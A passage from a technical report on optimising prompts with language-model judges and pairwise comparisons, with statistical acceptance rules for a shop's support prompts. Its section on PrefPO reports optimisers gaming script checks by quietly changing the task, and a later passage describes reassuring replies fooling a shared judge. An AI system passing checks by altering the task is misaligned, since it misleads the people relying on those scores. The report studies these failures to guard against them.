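Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization is the cheapest. Each of its ten rounds takes eight model calls: one to write a new prompt, three to answer the questions and four to judge. On five benchmarks with known answers, Xiang and colleagues report an average score of 66.9, against 63.8 for a standard step-by-step prompt and 66.6 for the best of five rival optimisers. It cost $0.15 per benchmark, while the rivals cost between $2.71 and $13.14. The 0.3-point lead is too small to mean much, but matching the rivals at that price is an achievement.

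It bases each decision on very little evidence, though. Even four wins in four rounds would just miss the 5% significance level, because a fair coin would give the same result 6.25% of the time. All four rounds also use the same three answers, so they only remeasure one small sample. On one benchmark, using more questions helped at first, then stopped helping or did harm. Xiang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the judge reads all the answers in one call and handles the longer text poorly. The shop avoids this problem by judging each message separately.

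Feedback Descent used a language model as judge only for drawings. For prompts, it kept the version with the highest measured accuracy, and for molecules it used a computed score. After five rounds, its drawings won every comparison with drawings made by a single direct request in 32 of 40 settings, and at least half of the comparisons in the other eight. A language model also judged these comparisons, so the results don't show whether people would agree. Requiring the judge to pick the same drawing whichever is shown first protects against position bias, but a drawing can still win by chance.

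Lee and colleagues also tested how much comparisons help the optimiser design molecules. The average score was 9.91 with written feedback on each comparison, 8.17 when the proposer was told only whether the last molecule had won, and 8.13 with no feedback at all. A win or loss alone is enough for deciding whether to keep a candidate, but it gives the proposer very little help in writing the next one.

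*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) keeps a pool of prompts instead of a single incumbent. Each round, the optimiser draws two prompts, a judge compares their outputs, and a second model rewrites the losing prompt using the judge's criticism. The optimiser adds the new version to the pool and removes nothing, so a wrong verdict does less damage than in the shop's loop. It makes the final choice by absolute score, picking the prompt with the highest accuracy on validation questions or the highest pass rate over 20 runs.

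On nine sets of reasoning problems, PrefPO averaged 87.5% accuracy, close to the 87.3% and 87.0% of two leading optimisers that use labelled data. Without labels on the training examples, it averaged 83.9%. In a test on writing instructions, upgrading the model that rewrites prompts helped more than upgrading the judge. Starting with GPT-4o in both roles, switching the rewriter to GPT-5 raised the success rate by 11.5 points, while switching the judge raised it by 6.1.

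*DUEL-EVOLVE* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful use of noisy comparisons. It improves answers to individual questions, using one model to write and judge them. It discards verdicts that change when the two answers swap order, then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the rest to estimate each answer's strength, with a margin of error. It compares the most promising answers more often and drops an answer once the upper bound on its strength falls below the highest lower bound among the answers. At the end, it returns the answer with the highest estimated strength, even if the margins overlap.

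On 150 mathematics problems, Duel-Evolve reached 94% accuracy, at least 20 points more than any other method tested, including Feedback Descent. On 99 programming problems, it solved 37.4%, more than 12 points ahead of Feedback Descent and GEPA. Sharing information across many comparisons probably helped, but Duel-Evolve also generated 12 new answers per round in mathematics and 40 in programming, while Feedback Descent follows a single line of candidates. Karlekar and colleagues warn that Duel-Evolve will amplify any consistent bias in the judge.

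None of the four studies compares its optimiser with a version in which the same judge gives absolute scores. The methods they compare against mostly use known answers, propose changes differently or generate more candidates. The results show that an optimiser can succeed using pairwise comparisons, but not that it would have done worse with absolute scores.

### The gaming that PrefPO found

Singhal and colleagues also checked whether the improved prompts expressed the original task. They used 148 prompts with instructions that a script can check, such as a minimum number of sentences, and compared PrefPO with TextGrad, an optimiser that rewrites a prompt using criticism of its latest output. PrefPO's final prompts passed the script's checks on all 20 runs in 82.4% of cases, and TextGrad's did so in 84.5%.

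But many of the prompts passed by changing the task. In one, TextGrad turned "at least 50" sentences into "exactly 65", which gives the model a safety margin but forbids valid answers. Others lowered a limit of 300 words to 200 or banned words that the original allowed. GPT-4.1, voting three times on each prompt, flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts, so some of the flags are probably wrong.

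Singhal and colleagues suggest that because comparisons are easier to make reliably than scores, they lead to more cautious edits. Their experiment can't confirm this, because TextGrad rewrites the same prompt repeatedly, while PrefPO makes fewer successive rewrites. That difference alone could explain why TextGrad's prompts grew to 14.7 times their original length, compared with 4.7 times for PrefPO. When PrefPO was told to make only minimal changes, 31% of its prompts were flagged, but only 75.7% of its prompts passed all 20 runs.

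PrefPO's judge reads the outputs but not the prompts, so a prompt can't win just because its instructions sound good. But the judge also can't detect when a rewrite has changed the task, so someone at the shop should read each accepted prompt before it goes live.

### Three ways to combine scores and comparisons

The shop can use a mean score, a win rate and a fixed standard together if it decides beforehand how they fit.

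The simplest combination is an absolute floor followed by a pairwise test. The floor covers things that no gain in style should offset, such as wrong refund terms or unsafe advice about an oven. Since it doesn't depend on the incumbent, small losses can't add up over many rounds. If *n* replies contain no failure, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 200 replies this is 1.5%, so even with no failures in the sample, the prompt could still fail once in every 70 replies. The floor must also allow for false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of good replies, a flawless prompt has an 87% chance of at least one flag in 200. A person should read the flagged replies before the loop rejects a candidate because of them.

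A second way to combine the rules is to split the pairwise verdict by criterion. The judge states which reply better solves the problem and, separately, which is clearer and more polite. The shop can then require that a candidate clearly win on solving the problem and not lose badly on clarity and politeness. With a single overall verdict, a charming reply can beat a more useful one without the reason being visible.

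How the shop combines the criteria affects its error rate. If a candidate must pass every test, each test can keep its 5% level, because a candidate that should fail any one of them has at most a 5% chance of passing that one. If winning on any of three criteria is enough, the candidate has three chances to pass by luck, so the shop should divide the 5% by three. This raises the requirement from 113 to 116 wins in 200 under the exact test. One call can cover all the criteria, but the judge's first answer may influence the others. Making a separate call for each criterion reduces that risk but multiplies the cost.

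The third combination uses paired score differences and asks for a comparison only when the scores tie. For each message, the value is

- the candidate's score minus the incumbent's, if they differ;
- +*c* or −*c*, if they tie and the judge prefers the candidate's or the incumbent's reply in both orders;
- 0, if they tie and the verdict changes with the order.

The shop accepts the candidate if the lower confidence bound on the mean of these values is above zero. The constant *c* should be well below one point, say 0.25, to limit the harm from spurious preferences between replies the judge has already scored as equal. Suppose 100 of the 200 messages tie, and a bias toward the candidate's tone leads the judge to prefer the candidate's reply on 65 of them. The net 30 wins add 30 × 0.25/200 ≈ 0.04 points to the mean, about a fifth of the usual margin of 0.19. In a plain win rate, the same bias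 would add 7.5 percentage points, which is more than the margin.

If the incumbent's scores are already recorded, this rule takes 200 calls plus two for every tie. A full balanced comparison takes 400, so the rule saves calls only if fewer than half of the messages tie. In Landesberg's data more than half tied, so the shop should count its ties before expecting to save calls.

The shop could instead run a full pairwise test whenever the score difference is inconclusive. That gives a candidate two ways to pass and could raise the false acceptance rate to nearly 10%. Running each test at the 2.5% level keeps the total within 5%, and a candidate then needs 115 wins in 200 to pass the pairwise test.

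### One decision from first check to verdict

Suppose the shop combines a floor, a score difference and a comparison by criterion. The candidate is the prompt that tells the model to give the refund deadline in the first sentence. Of the 200 messages, 60 are about refunds. The shop has set every limit in advance and runs the cheapest checks first.

1. A script checks the format and length. Replies may be at most 20% longer than the original prompt's, and these are 6% longer. This takes no judge calls.
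2. Another script compares the deadline in each of the 60 refund replies with the shop's policy. All 60 are correct. This takes no judge calls either.
3. The judge reads each of the candidate's 200 replies alone, reports any breach of policy and gives a score from 1 to 10. It flags four replies. A member of staff reads them and confirms one breach, an unapproved discount. The shop allows one, which limits the true rate to about 2.4%. This takes 200 calls.
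4. The judge scores the incumbent's 200 replies again, so that a lucky old score doesn't distort the result. The candidate's mean is 0.10 higher, with a lower bound of −0.09. The shop requires only that the bound be above −0.25, to exclude a serious loss. This takes another 200 calls.
5. The judge compares each pair of replies in both orders on two criteria, with no ties allowed. This takes 400 calls.

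In the last step, a message counts as a win or loss if both orders give the same verdict, and as half a win if the verdict changes.

| Criterion | Wins | Losses | Split | Win rate | 95% lower bound | Required bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 78 | 48 | 74 | 0.575 | 0.530 | above 0.50 |
| Clear and polite | 50 | 44 | 106 | 0.515 | 0.475 | above 0.45 |

The candidate passes both tests, and the shop accepts it after 800 judge calls and a quick look at four replies. The shop would have rejected it under rule (c) alone, because the lower bound on the score difference is below zero.

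Most candidates need fewer calls because they fail earlier. Suppose three of ten candidates fail a script, two fail the policy check, one fails on the score difference and four reach the comparison. The total is 4,000 calls, an average of 400 per candidate, which is the same as running a balanced comparison on all ten.

The extra checks reject some good candidates. A candidate with a true win rate of 57.5% on the main criterion would pass the win-rate test about 86% of the time. If it also passes each of the policy, deadline, score and politeness checks 95% of the time, independently, its chance of passing all five is about 70%.

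| Check | What it catches | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Format and length | Unreadable output, replies that keep growing | A change of tone at the same length |
| Deadline script | Wrong refund deadlines | Any error the script doesn't look for |
| Policy floor | Frequent breaches, even if the incumbent has them too | Rare breaches, and those the judge doesn't recognise |
| Score difference | Large losses on a minority of replies | Small average losses |
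| Win rate on the main criterion | Most candidates that were merely lucky | Anything the judge mistakes for a solution |
| Win rate on clarity and politeness | Help that comes with confusing or rude replies | A small loss of clarity |

A candidate can pass all six checks and still leave customers' problems unsolved. Suppose the new replies also sound more reassuring, so customers believe their problem is solved and then have to write again a week later. The replies give the right deadlines, are an acceptable length and break no policy. The judge gives them good scores and prefers them as solutions. Four of the six checks depend on the same judge, so passing all four is much weaker evidence than passing four independent checks.

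If the judge's preference for reassurance moves the neutral point to 0.55, the lower bound of 0.530 on the main criterion is too low, and the shop should have rejected this prompt. The shop could discover the mistake by having people judge the held-out audit or by counting how many customers write again.
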